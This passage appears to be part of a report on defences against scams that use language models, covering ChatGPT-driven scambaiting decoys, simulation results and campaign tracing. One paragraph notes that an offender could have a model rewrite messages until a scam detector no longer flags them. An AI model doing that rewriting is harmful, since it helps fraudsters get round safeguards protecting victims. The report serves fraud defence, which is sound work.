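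Defenders can get scammers to reveal where they want money sent, without waiting for a victim to pay. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed five months of operation of a system that used ChatGPT to pose as a willing victim by email. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that scammers had used, and scammers at 466 of them (17.7%) supplied details of an account for receiving money. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days.

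Slightly more than half of the scammers never replied, about half of them because their addresses had already stopped working. Among those who replied, Siadati and colleagues put the success rate at about 32%, although their counts (466 out of 1,285) give 36%. People reviewed every message before it was sent. In the phase when they could also edit the replies, they sent 69% unchanged. The success rate among scammers who replied was 34% in that phase and 31% when reviewers could not edit, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

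The operators passed the details to financial institutions and the authorities. The 466 disclosures may cover fewer than 466 accounts, since scammers can share accounts. The number of disclosures also does not measure how many accounts banks closed or how quickly the scammers replaced them. Some accounts may belong to romance fraud victims who do not know that they are passing on stolen money.

In the Chatterbox data, 16.9% of conversations with scammers yielded a useful lead, such as a payment account, a web link or an email address. Among conversations that moved to WhatsApp, the share was 36.9%. Scammers also tested their targets, asking for a selfie in a fifth of conversations. The scams were not specifically romance scams, which take longer to reach the subject of money. Running the language model as a decoy cost only about $2 a day at peak usage, so long conversations add little expense,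 but the people who supervise it cost much more.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models what happens if scammers automate too. In its simulations, scamming stops being profitable once decoys make up a large enough share of scammers' contacts, and defenders have the advantage when both sides improve at the same pace. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and decoys are probably still a tiny share of scammers' actual contacts.

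Wasting a scammer's time can also hurt trafficked workers, whose managers may punish them for missing a quota. A decoy that obtains the account details and then ends the conversation is easier to justify than one designed to keep it going as long as possible.

### When it does not matter who wrote the messages

Some proposed defences work only against AI. Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could ask a partner they suspect to do tasks that models often do badly, such as certain kinds of counting or spatial reasoning. But newer models may pass, and a scam operation with human staff could have a person answer.

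Payment delays, refunds, letters and the closure of receiving accounts work the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the scammer's messages. So does tracing the details that scammers reuse. A model can reword a message at almost no cost, but a new bank account or phone number still takes money and effort to obtain. Ma and colleagues examined 102,054 reports of many kinds of scam and linked more than 30% of them to campaigns through shared details such as phone numbers, email addresses and web domains. The largest campaign accounted for 3,809 reports.

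Conversation detectors flag a scammer's behavior, so they can catch both human scammers and language models. However, an offender with a copy of the detector could have a model rewrite each message until it no longer triggered an alert. The request for money would be harder to hide, so detection is most dependable late in the scam, when the victim is already attached.

The dating apps that Anthropic found would have avoided most of these measures because they took money through small in-app charges. A bank would have had no large transfer to hold, and a decoy would have had no money mule's account to uncover.
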